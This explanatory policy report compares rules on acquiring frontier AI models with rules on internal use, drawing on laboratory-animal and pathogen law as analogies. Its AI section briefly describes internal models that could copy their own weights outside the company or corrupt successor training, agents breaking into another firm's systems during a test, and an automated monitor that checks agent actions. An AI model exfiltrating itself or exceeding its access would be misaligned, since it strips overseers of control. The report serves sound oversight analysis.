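# Rules on who may obtain frontier AI models and rules on how they are used inside organisations

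## Obtaining a model and using it inside an organisation

Some rules on advanced AI determine who may obtain a model, including who may buy, export or download it, or open an account to use it. Others govern what an organisation, including the company that built the model, does with a model it already has. Older fields of research regulation, such as those for laboratory animals, dangerous pathogens and human tissue, also control both acquisition and use.

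### Frontier models and the ways of having one

The AI rules mostly concern frontier models, which *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, which makes it hard to use in law, so several legislatures instead use the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

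As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a fragment of text) the model trains on. Two of these compute an output and about four work out the corrections. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

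A computation threshold is attractive because the developer can calculate the figure before training starts, whereas nobody knows the model's abilities until it exists. Sexton calls training computation a workable proxy but wants definitions that follow capabilities more closely. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credits its own use of Claude with some of this gain in efficiency. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus describes advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources.

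The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a trigger based on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing, which would cover the whole developer regardless of the size of any one model. SB 53 partly uses a company-level test, since its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that US states and foreign governments still differed on key definitions and scope.

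One way for an organisation to have a frontier model is to hold its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with that file can run the model without the developer, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. Another way is to use the model through an online interface. The weights stay on the supplier's servers, the customer sends requests and gets answers, and the supplier can keep records and close the account. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this sort of access as tiered, metered and logged.

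The third way is to develop the model. A developer also holds the weights, but nobody sold or sent them to it. A rule triggered by a sale, an export or a download therefore doesn't cover the developer's own possession of the model, even though the developer is certain to have it first.

### From training to a customer's office

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), an early version was in use inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan to put the model on general sale, on the grounds that wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Most models are released more widely.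 OpenAI kept GPT-4 in house for about six months, then released it to the public and to firms, which used it in their own offices.

A rule can attach at any point along that path.

| Stage | What happens | Where a rule can attach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer runs the computation that produces the weights | A set amount of computation; the purchase or export of chips |
| Internal use | The developer's staff do real work with the model | First use for real work; new permissions for the model |
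| Testing | Staff and invited outsiders look for dangerous abilities | A test result above a stated level |
| Limited release | Chosen partners get access | First supply to anyone outside the developer |
| General release | Anyone may subscribe, or download the weights if the developer publishes them | Sale, export or publication; in EU law, "placing on the market", the first making available in the Union |
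| Customer's internal use | A firm or agency puts the model to work | A particular use, such as ranking job applicants |

The distinctions between the table's rows are less clear in practice. Anthropic put several snapshots of its model Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training, according to company documentation quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). Testing also overlaps with internal use. A law that requires an assessment "before internal use" may therefore apply to a model that is still changing from week to week. Kwon and Casper expect such changes to continue after training, because an in-house system has no outside customers who need a stable version. Its developer can keep tuning it and connecting it to other systems without anything that resembles a release.

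Developers can also release a model to varying degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options, and argues that different levels of risk may call for different ones. All of these options give people outside the developer access to the model, so they all count as external deployment.

The phrase "internal use" is ambiguous because it can describe both a customer's use of a model and a developer's use of its own. A law firm that runs Claude over its contracts uses a model internally, and so does Anthropic when it runs Claude over its own code. But the law firm has accepted a supplier's terms of use, the supplier can see traffic and suspend the account, and the firm's professional regulator has powers over how it treats clients. None of these checks exists for Anthropic's use of its own model. The developer's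 case is called internal deployment, and the law firm's case is a customer's internal use.

Definitions of internal deployment vary in breadth. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Delaney and colleagues also include a developer's in-house use of a released model if the in-house version has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The broader definition is more useful for judging a law, because a model can still harm its developer's own systems after customers get a milder version. Internal deployment can also be permanent. Stix and colleagues give the example of TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests that Meta used only on Instagram and Facebook.

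### Why use inside the developer matters

Staff may use a different version of a model from the one customers get. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Such versions are useful because testers cannot find out what a model can do if it keeps refusing. But an employee with bad intentions could get the same help from them.

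A model that helps to build its successor may also need permissions that a public chatbot lacks, such as reading and changing the company's private code and launching training runs. Stix and colleagues point out that this access could extend to the model's own oversight systems. If the model malfunctioned or was misused, it could corrupt the training of the next one or copy its own weights outside the company. Harm can reach outsiders before any release, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

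It is less clear how worrying ordinary internal use is. Kwon and Casper present the developers' argument that a company controls the environment and knows its users, so it can accept risks that it could not accept from anonymous customers. Stix and colleagues argue, however, that companies have less incentive to invest in safeguards when no customer will see the result. In April 2025 they also acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what permissions internal models had, and that much of their account was inference.

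More evidence is now available, nearly all of it from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with software tools) were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or just over 21,000. So at least one developer supervises its internal models, and does so on a large scale.

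In the same disclosure, Anthropic estimated AI's share of its research and development. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the technology, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). In August, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. At that level, it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at level 5. The figures are Anthropic's own. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, Claude agents picked out some 15,000 activities from internal messages and documents and then rated Claude's own contribution to each.

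For coding the latest figure is higher. Anthropic's prospectus attributes more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026 to Claude. Infobae points out that the document does not define a contribution or reveal how much of the code goes into service without human changes, and that no third party has verified the company's operating metrics. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* adds a measure in money. At the prices that customers pay, Anthropic's own use of Claude has been worth more per month than its wage bill, leaving out share awards, since April 2026. (Customer prices are not costs, so this says more about the volume of use than about what Anthropic gives up for it.)

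Outsiders have had some access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because the staff survey behind it was small and badly framed. METR then ran its own study inside the company from August to October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's part in the research accounted for most of the gain. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. One person's speed on a task is not the same as a company's rate of progress, but the gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on staff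 impressions.

### Four questions for any rule

Because a rule can attach at so many points, its title is a poor guide to what it covers. Four questions do better:

1. What event triggers the rule?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. What does it reach after acquisition, once an organisation has the model?
4. Who outside the organisation can check?

Suppose a country passes a one-sentence law that bars developers from selling, licensing or exporting a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until they have filed a test report with the ministry of technology. A company called Harrow finishes such a model in January. For six months its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, some of them with a helpful-only version. In July Harrow files its report and sells online access to a bank. The bank wants the model for summarising contracts, but by autumn it is using the model to rank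 loan applications.

The law applies only when a model is sold, so Harrow has no duties to the ministry from January to June. It binds Harrow as a seller but does not bind the bank, and it does not regulate what happens after a model is acquired. The bank breaks no rule when it moves from using the model for contracts to using it for loans, and Harrow would break none if it let its in-house version edit the code that trains the next model. As for checking, the ministry first learns about the model in July, from a document that Harrow wrote.

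The ministry could instead require a report when training passes 10^26 operations. Harrow would then have to report before the six months of internal use, which would be an improvement, but the bank would remain unrestricted. Alternatively, the law could bind anyone who uses a large model to rank loan applicants. That would catch the bank in the autumn if somebody noticed the change of use, but it would not cover Harrow's engineers. If Harrow published the weights instead of selling access, there would be no list of customers to ask about how they use the model.

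Kwon and Casper trace the first version of such a law, which applies only once a model is sold, to the regulation of ordinary products, which are developed and then sold, and where the danger lies in what buyers do with them. That approach works well enough for simple products such as toasters. They observe that US regulators start earlier with nuclear plants and medicines, with inspectors working on site at reactors and drug companies submitting their trial protocols before testing begins.

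Harrow's ministry has no such right of entry, and access by invitation has limits. At Anthropic, METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff, but the company could redact the published study. METR says the study omits most of the evidence METR had found most useful, to keep confidential data from competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

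## Laboratory animals: rules on supply without rules on experiments, and the reverse

Britain and the United States both passed laws on laboratory animals after public scandals, and each law regulated the stage at which the scandal had occurred. In the 1870s the British public was outraged by surgery on conscious animals, so Parliament licensed experiments but did not regulate the supply of animals. In the 1960s Americans read about stolen pets being sold to laboratories, so Congress licensed the dealers but kept government inspectors out of the experiments. Britain began to regulate supply 110 years after its first law, and the United States began to require review of experiments before they started 19 years after its first law.

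### Britain licenses the experiment

The UK's *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1876 made it an offence to perform a painful experiment on a living vertebrate without a licence from the Secretary of State. The experimenter had to be seeking new physiological knowledge, or knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering. The animal had to stay under anaesthetic throughout, and if it was likely to wake in pain or had a serious injury, the experimenter had to kill it before it woke. Curare, which paralyses an animal without dulling its pain, did not count as an anaesthetic. The Act also barred experiments to illustrate lectures or to practise manual skill.

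A licence on its own therefore allowed only experiments that the animal would hardly feel. A researcher who wanted to leave out the anaesthetic, let the animal wake up, demonstrate to students or test an earlier discovery also needed a certificate for that. A certificate to leave out the anaesthetic had to state that the drug would defeat the purpose of the experiment. For a dog or cat, it also had to explain why no other kind of animal would do.

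Scientists decided whether an experiment deserved an exemption. The president of a leading scientific or medical body, such as the Royal Society, had to sign each certificate, as did a professor of medicine or a related science unless the applicant was one. No one could sign their own certificate. The applicant then had to send a copy to the Secretary of State and wait a week before using the certificate. The Secretary of State could cancel it at any time.

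This arrangement was a compromise. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1985), one peer recalled that the Earl of Carnarvon had introduced the bill in May 1876, late in the session. The peer said that the bill was at first closer to a ban on vivisection, and that the medical profession defeated the stronger version even though Queen Victoria supported Carnarvon. Hamilton, in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876*, describes a clash between medical scientists who insisted on regulating themselves and welfare groups who claimed the public had a right to shape what scientists did.

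Government inspectors visited registered laboratories. An offender faced a fine of up to £50 for a first offence, and a fine of up to £100 or up to three months in prison for a repeat offence. But nobody could prosecute a licence holder without the minister's written consent.

The 1876 Act did not govern how experimenters obtained animals. It did not require breeders to hold a licence or dealers to keep records. A physiologist who bought a stolen dog and anaesthetised it properly committed no offence under the Act, though the general law on theft might have applied to the seller.

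Parliament closed this gap in 1986. The Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, told the Commons that his bill would control the breeding and supply of laboratory animals for the first time (Hansard, 1986). Sir Dudley Smith, an MP, asked whether it would end the practice of taking cats and dogs from the streets for experiments, which he said was now very rare but worried many people. Hurd said it would. Neither man gave a count, so it is hard to tell how much harm the gap was doing by then.

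The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires anyone who breeds certain listed species for experiments, or keeps them to supply to laboratories, to hold a government certificate for the premises. The certificate names a person responsible for the animals' daily care, and a vet or other qualified adviser. Laboratories need a similar certificate. Dogs and cats must come from a certified breeding establishment unless the minister grants an exception. In a debate recorded in Hansard, a member asked why there should be any exceptions. An amendment in April, also recorded in Hansard, required breeders, suppliers and laboratories to record where each animal came from and what happened to it.

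The Act tightened control of experiments too. A researcher now needs a personal licence, which covers competence, and a project licence, which covers the programme of work and limits how much an animal may suffer. Applicants for a project licence must declare that they considered alternatives to live animals and had good grounds for rejecting them. Hurd said that the bill "bans hardly anything, but it controls everything". The Act was looser than the old law in one respect, because it let surgeons practise microsurgery on animals.

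The UK Parliament brought the Act fully into force on 1 January 1990, and it remains the framework. Westminster Brief's *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes the latest changes, which ministers laid before Parliament in March 2026, as technical. The Act came so late partly because the old system was adaptable. Hurd credited inspectors and scientists with adapting it to work that its Victorian drafters could not have foreseen. A committee whose work he drew on had reported in 1965, but governments took two more decades to produce a bill that both researchers and welfare bodies would accept.

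### The United States licenses the dealer

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative History of the Animal Welfare Act* cites two magazine articles from the months before Congress acted. The first, in *Sports Illustrated* in November 1965, was about lost pets that ended up in laboratories, and the second appeared in *Life* in February 1966. *Poage Bill Reported Favorably by Subcommittee* (1966), from the newsletter of the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaigning group, describes the photographs in *Life*. They showed an emaciated pointer from an Oklahoma dog auction, a raid on a Maryland dealer, and three pets that had made it home. One pet was a crossbred hound that walked seven children to school every day. A dog warden picked it up on its way back and sold it to Harvard Medical School.

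Demand for laboratory animals had grown with public funding. *Senate Report 1281 on 1966 Animal Welfare Act* (Senate Committee on Commerce, 1966) noted that federal grants for biomedical research had multiplied twelvefold since the early 1950s. It estimated that unregulated dealers handled hundreds of thousands of animals a year. W. R. Poage, the Texas congressman who sponsored the House bill, claimed that laboratories used well over two million dogs and cats a year, at a cost of almost $50 million. The Department of Agriculture did not know how many dealers there were.

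The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-544* (1966), the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act, required a licence for anyone who traded dogs or cats across state lines for research. To get one, a dealer first had to show the Secretary of Agriculture that the premises met federal standards. A licensed dealer had to mark each dog or cat, record its previous ownership and keep it for five business days before selling it. The wait gave owners and the police time to trace a missing pet.

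Laboratories had lighter duties than dealers. A research facility that used dogs or cats had to register with the Department of Agriculture, keep records of them, and buy only from licensed dealers or sources exempt under the Act. Registration did not let the Secretary turn a laboratory away or shut it down. A dealer who broke the law risked a $1,000 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the licence, whereas a laboratory was ordered to stop and owed $500 a day only if it knowingly disobeyed.

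The Act also required the Secretary to set standards of care for dealers and laboratories, including standards for housing, food, water, ventilation and veterinary treatment. These applied to monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits as well as dogs and cats. But a laboratory that used only rabbits had no duties under the Act, which defined a research facility as one that used dogs or cats.

Even the rules on supply had gaps. The Animal Welfare Institute (1967) pointed out that a small hospital or commercial laboratory could still buy from a small local dealer who had no federal licence, if the animals stayed within the state and the buyer received no federal money. Municipal dog pounds needed no licence either, and researchers had wanted them left out. In *Telephone Conversation with Dr. Maurice Visscher* (1966), a transcript of a call on 26 May, the physiologist Maurice Visscher and the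 surgeon Clarence Dennis worry that an earlier draft might stop laboratories from getting pound dogs. The hound in *Life* had reached Harvard through a dog warden, and if the warden was selling for a municipal pound, the new Act would not have prevented the sale.

### Who decided when research began

Section 18 barred the Secretary from inspecting animals, or regulating how a laboratory treated them, "during actual research or experimentation". Because the section added "as determined by such research facility", each laboratory could decide when an animal lost the Act's protection and when it regained it.

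The Senate committee had written that a laboratory must make this decision in good faith. Negotiators from the two chambers then settled the final text. Their explanation, the U.S. Congress' *1966 Act Conference Report No. 1848* (1966), left the decision to "the research facility itself" and did not mention good faith. It also counted the use of animals for teaching as research. The Act did not require a laboratory to notify anyone that an experiment had begun or to record the date. If an inspector found a dog without water in a laboratory kennel, the staff could reply that the dog was part of an experiment, and the inspector had no authority to overrule them.

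The same clause limited the police. The Act let them search laboratories for lost pets, but the negotiators added that officers could not inspect an animal during actual research. Police therefore could not inspect a stolen dog once an experiment on it had begun, even though the Act's first stated purpose was to protect owners from theft.

The British law of 1876 was stricter, requiring a physiologist who wanted to leave out the anaesthetic to get other people's signatures and tell the minister. In 1966 an American laboratory could grant itself the exemption without telling anyone outside. Any law that exempts research, as the EU AI Act does, can likewise let organisations exempt themselves without outsiders knowing.

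### Why Congress drew the line there

The clause came from a compromise between two bills. The House bill covered only dogs and cats, and it ruled out federal standards of care after the animals reached a laboratory. It passed by 352 votes to 10, according to Voteview's *89th Congress > House > Vote 244* (1966). Several of its supporters wanted it to go further. In the Congressional Record's *U.S. House of Rep. Debate on Animal Welfare Act* (1966), Representative Springer of Illinois said that the bill took care of animals "up to the door of the laboratory" and did nothing beyond it. He estimated that 90 per cent of laboratories treated animals humanely and regretted that the bill would not reach the rest, though he gave no basis for the figure.

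At its hearings, the Senate committee heard that some laboratories, especially older ones, also kept animals in cramped quarters with poor care. Senator Monroney pressed for rules that applied inside laboratories. The final Act followed the Senate's approach by regulating how laboratories housed and cared for animals, but it did not regulate the experiments themselves.

Researchers' broadest argument for keeping the government out was that animal experiments saved human lives. Poage accepted this, and told the House that if Congress had to choose between the suffering of animals and the suffering of mankind, it should favour people. Researchers also argued that the Department of Agriculture had no business judging science. The Department agreed, and Visscher reported that the Secretary of Agriculture had said the last thing he wanted to do was get inside scientific laboratories. Department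 officials had testified that they might have to inspect 7,000 laboratories, which would cost $2 million to $3 million a year to administer, not including the cost of better buildings.

Some speakers argued that laboratories would look after their animals anyway. Springer said a company president had told him that unhealthy animals were of no use to the firm. That is a fair reason to expect decent food and clean cages, but a weaker one to expect pain relief, since an animal can suffer without spoiling the results. Dennis had a more political worry, that the proposed rules repeated the mistake people had made in England in 1876, which, as he put it, "got them to where they are".

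Welfare groups counted the British precedent in a bill's favour. The Animal Welfare Institute preferred a rival measure, the Clark-Cleveland bill, because Britain, a major scientific country, had already tested its principles. According to the Animal Welfare Institute (1963), the sponsors of an earlier bill had revised it on the advice of Leon Bernstein, a physiologist who had worked under the British Act. They added a requirement for care after surgery, copying the wording from the American Physiological Society's own guidelines. The Institute could also cite Michigan, which had licensed laboratories since 1947. The state's health director told Poage that the system caused laboratories no particular hardship.

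The Institute scorned the researchers' alternative, a voluntary scheme in which scientists would visit each other's laboratories once every five years. It said that some of the visitors ran laboratories that kept dogs permanently caged and gave no painkillers after operations. When the Institute's representatives arrived at Georgetown University's medical school for an agreed visit, the school turned them away because it was preparing for the scheme's inspectors. These are a campaigner's accounts of its opponents, but an outside inspector could have checked the particular failings they describe.

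*Telephone conversation with Mr. Holt* (1966), a transcript from the day the Senate passed its bill, shows how the researchers' lobby saw the result. Holt, at the office of the National Society for Medical Research, tells Dennis that the text gives laboratories "a veto power" over the Department. He also concedes that it is hard to decide in good faith when an animal is in research. He says the main humane societies were "up in arms" because they thought the bill did nothing. Friends in Congress had advised the lobby not to kill the bill, and Holt concludes that "we've bought some time".

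The argument about competence was a good reason to keep farm inspectors from redesigning experiments, but not to let the laboratory alone decide when an experiment had started. Congress could have required a written plan with a start date, or a vet's signature, without interfering in the experiments themselves.

### Pain relief in 1970 and committees in 1985

Dennis had guessed that Congress would be listening to the welfare groups again within two years, but it took four. The House Committee on Agriculture's *1970 Amendments to AWA, House Report No. 91-1651* (1970) explains that adequate veterinary care would now include the appropriate use of pain-killing drugs. The amended law also covered zoos, circuses and wholesale pet dealers, and it could extend to any warm-blooded animal the Secretary designated, with some exceptions. Laboratories had to show once a year that they followed professional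 standards on anaesthetics and painkillers during experiments.

That was the first federal duty concerning the experiment itself, but the laboratory reported on its own conduct. The committee wrote that the research scientist "still holds the key to the laboratory door", and it again let the facility decide when an animal was in research. Members said they expected the research to be done with compassion.

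The larger change came in 1985, when the Improved Standards for Laboratory Animals Act required each research facility to appoint an institutional animal care and use committee of at least three people, including a vet and someone with no other tie to the facility. The committee inspects the laboratory's animal areas twice a year and reviews experiments before they begin. According to the National Academies' *How Do Laws and Regulations Govern the Use and Care of Animals?*, researchers must consider methods that do not involve animals and consult an experienced laboratory vet before any experiment that might cause pain. Federal inspectors make unannounced visits.

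Congress had also changed its stated reason for oversight. In 1966 the negotiators had promised researchers an "unfettered opportunity" to do their work. The findings in the U.S. Congress' *Animal Welfare Act as Amended (7 USC, 2131-2156)* describe measures that meet public concern about laboratory animals as important to the progress of research.

Under the 1985 law, the Secretary still may not dictate how scientists design or conduct experiments, and the facility still determines what counts as actual research. But classifying work as actual research no longer exempts it from all review, because the committee's duties continue during the research.

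### One dog under three versions of the law

A dealer might buy a hound at an auction and sell it to a medical school in another state. A surgeon there might then operate on its heart and observe its recovery for three weeks. The table shows the duties in the 1966 Act and what each amendment added.

| Where the dog is | 1966 | Added in 1970 | Added in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the dealer | Licence, identity mark, records, five-day wait, standards of care | Pain-killing drugs as part of veterinary care | Exercise for dogs |
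| At the sale | The school must have registered, and records the purchase | Nothing | Nothing |
| In the school's kennel, before research | Standards of care; federal inspection | Pain-killing drugs as part of veterinary care | Exercise for dogs; committee inspections |
| On the operating table | No federal standard | Yearly report on the use of anaesthetics and painkillers | Committee review beforehand; alternatives considered; vet consulted |
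| In recovery, if the school counts this as research | No federal standard | The same yearly report | Care after surgery must form part of the plan |
| After the research | Standards of care return; inspectors may confiscate a suffering dog | Pain-killing drugs as part of veterinary care | Committee inspections |

The amendments barely changed the rules on supplying the dog, which Congress had dealt with in 1966. They made the most difference to the three weeks of recovery. Suppose that in the second week the dog is in pain and nobody treats it. In 1966 the school could say that the observation period was part of the experiment, and an inspector could do nothing, because the Senate committee had limited the power to confiscate laboratory animals to those whose use in experiments was over. In 1970 the school would have described its use of painkillers in its own words in its yearly report,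 probably too late to help this dog. From 1985 the surgeon had to plan the dog's aftercare before operating, and other people had to approve the plan.

Under the British Act of 1876, the surgeon would have needed a licence for the operation and a certificate to let the dog wake afterwards, but the dealer would have needed no permission to sell the dog.

### What remains outside, and how well the committees work

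The American law still leaves out most laboratory animals. According to *The Animal Welfare Act*, a factsheet from the Department of Agriculture's inspection service (APHIS), a 2002 amendment excluded birds, rats and mice bred for research. Mice and rats are by far the most common laboratory mammals. A committee reviews many of the experiments on them because a second 1985 law, the Health Research Extension Act, gave legal force to much of the Public Health Service's policy on research animals, which covers all vertebrates. That policy applies to institutions that take the Service's money, so a company that funds its own mouse experiments can be outside both laws. In Britain, the 1986 Act protects laboratory mice regardless of who funds the experiment, because it covers every living vertebrate except humans.

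The committees share a weakness that a Detroit surgeon, testifying for the welfare side in 1966, identified in the voluntary inspection scheme. By Visscher's hostile account, he said that people employed by medical school deans could not judge those schools objectively, because their jobs depended on a favourable report. The head of the institution also appoints the modern committee, and most of its members may work there. The outside member and the federal inspectors are the checks on this.

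One official review did find an animal care committee inadequate. A panel examined a federal research centre after a *New York Times* article about the centre's treatment of animals, and the panel's most significant recommendations concerned the committee (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The review covered a single site that had already attracted complaints, so it cannot show how often committees fail. The centre's legal position was also unusual. It worked on livestock, and the Act does not cover farm animals in agricultural research, so the Act gave its committee no backing for that work. Two identical bills introduced in Congress in February 2015 would have extended the Act to farm animals in research at federal facilities.

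## Dangerous pathogens: rules on shipment before rules on possession and use

American rules on dangerous pathogens, like those on laboratory animals, began with a scandal over supply. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who belonged to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository that supplies microbes to laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, a telephone operator at the repository became suspicious and the police seized the vials before anyone could use them.

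Prosecutors had little to charge Harris with. He first faced a count of receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud over his order and got 18 months' probation. He said he had been researching a book on bacteriological warfare. Federal law already made it a crime to possess a germ "for use as a weapon", but the U.S. Code's definition of that phrase excludes research and other peaceful purposes, so unless prosecutors could prove that he planned to hurt someone, his offence was deceiving the seller.

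Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. The section required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of "select agents", the listed microbes and toxins that could do the most harm to public health. *Bioterrorism*, an official history from the Federal Select Agent Program, presents the section as a direct result of the Harris case.

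### The transfer rule of 1997

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within HHS, wrote the regulation (42 CFR 72.6). CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) sets out the final version and the agency's reasons. The regulation took effect on 15 April 1997.

The rule required anyone who sent or received a select agent to register first, including commercial suppliers, universities, government agencies and private individuals. An official at the facility certified that its laboratories met the federal biosafety standards for the agent, and CDC could inspect the premises before approving the application. CDC also planned to inspect every registered facility from time to time.

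Each transfer also needed a form, EA-101, which listed the sender and recipient, their registration numbers, the amount of the agent, and the recipient's proposed use. A responsible official at the receiving facility signed to confirm that the researcher worked there and that the laboratory was suitable. The sender then had to check that the recipient's registration was valid, and the recipient had 36 hours to acknowledge delivery. Both sides kept a copy of the form, and another went to a central repository that law enforcement could consult. A false statement on the form could bring five years in prison.

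These checks would probably have stopped Harris, who would have needed a registered facility and an official there to sign his order. But they applied only when an agent was shipped. When people asked whether the rule also governed possession, CDC replied that possession was "outside the scope of this final rule". A laboratory that already had a select agent in its collection didn't need to do anything until it transferred the agent.

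Suppose a veterinary school isolated anthrax from a dead cow in the 1960s and still had the culture in a freezer in 1998. That year a medical school ordered an anthrax sample from a supplier. The medical school had to register, certify its laboratory and accept inspections, and its form went into the government's files. The veterinary school appeared in no transfer records, although it held the same organism and might have guarded it less carefully. Harrow, the imaginary AI developer, was in the veterinary school's position during its six months of internal use.

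Even at a registered facility, the rule had little effect after delivery. Several people who commented on the draft criticized it for not covering transfers within a facility. CDC responded by requiring a record of each internal transfer, showing who received the agent, where, when and how much. The facility didn't have to complete a new EA-101 as long as the agent stayed at one mailing address and its intended use didn't change. A change of use therefore required a new form only if the agent was also transferred.

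CDC said it designed the rule to protect the public without burdening legitimate research, and to require as little new federal administration as possible. Section 511 required only rules on transfer, and gave the department 120 days to finish them. A few commenters objected that the rule would not protect anyone against terrorism. The idea of going beyond rules on transfer predated the anthrax attacks. Kellman (2001), in a law review article on biological terrorism, followed his discussion of Harris with a section on licensing the possession of pathogens.

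### The anthrax letters and the two Acts that followed

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent letters containing anthrax through the US mail. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, there were four letters, 22 people fell ill and five died, and decontaminating offices cost more than $23 million.

Investigators needed to know which laboratories held anthrax and who had access to it. CDC could not give them a complete list because its files under the transfer rule covered only shipments since April 1997. A laboratory that had acquired anthrax earlier and never transferred it could legally be missing from those files.

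Congress first regulated individuals, through the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001. The Act created two new offences. One was possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this prohibition as broader than the older one on weapons. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the holder meant to use the agent as a weapon.

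The other offence was for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent at all. Restricted persons include people convicted of or charged with a serious crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users, anyone whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. In its guidance to laboratories, CDC described the Act as a set of restrictions on persons, with criminal penalties.

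The PATRIOT Act still did not require anyone to tell the government where the agents were. The veterinary school could keep its anthrax without notifying anyone, as long as it had a good research reason and no restricted person had access.

The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 closed that gap. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), the interim rule that implemented the Act, covered possession and use inside the United States as well as transfers and imports. The Department of Agriculture issued parallel rules for agents that threaten animals and crops. Possession alone then required registration, and holding a listed agent without registering became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

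Under the new system, which became the select agent programme, a facility must tell the government which agents it has, where it keeps them and what work it does with them. It must have written plans for security, safety and emergencies, keep an inventory and a log of who enters, and report any theft or loss immediately. A few kinds of experiment need federal approval in advance, so the programme also covers some research decisions that the 1997 rule had left to the laboratory.

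Each person who will have access must first pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks whether they are a restricted person. The rules on transfer remained as one part of the larger system. HHS's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), replaced the 1997 regulation entirely.

### The insider

In August 2008, the FBI said it had concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters and had acted alone. Ivins had died the month before, so no court tested the case.

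A National Academies committee reviewed the scientific part of the investigation and reported in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link between the letters and a flask in Ivins's charge, but that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories use for research, so the anthrax probably came from a laboratory even if the case against Ivins is wrong.

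If the FBI was right, a register of possession would have helped investigators but would not have prevented the attack, because the Army institute had an obvious reason to hold anthrax and Ivins had one to handle it. The security risk assessment could also miss someone like him, since it is a check for convictions, court orders and similar facts on record. He was still working at the institute in 2008, five years after the new system began.

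The government tightened the checks on staff slowly. *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S* (Bane, 2015), a presentation by a CDC official, lists presidential orders in January 2009 and July 2010, a proposed rule in October 2011 and a final rule a year later. The final rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), shortened the list of select agents and put the most dangerous ones in a group called Tier 1, with specific requirements for physical and computer security.

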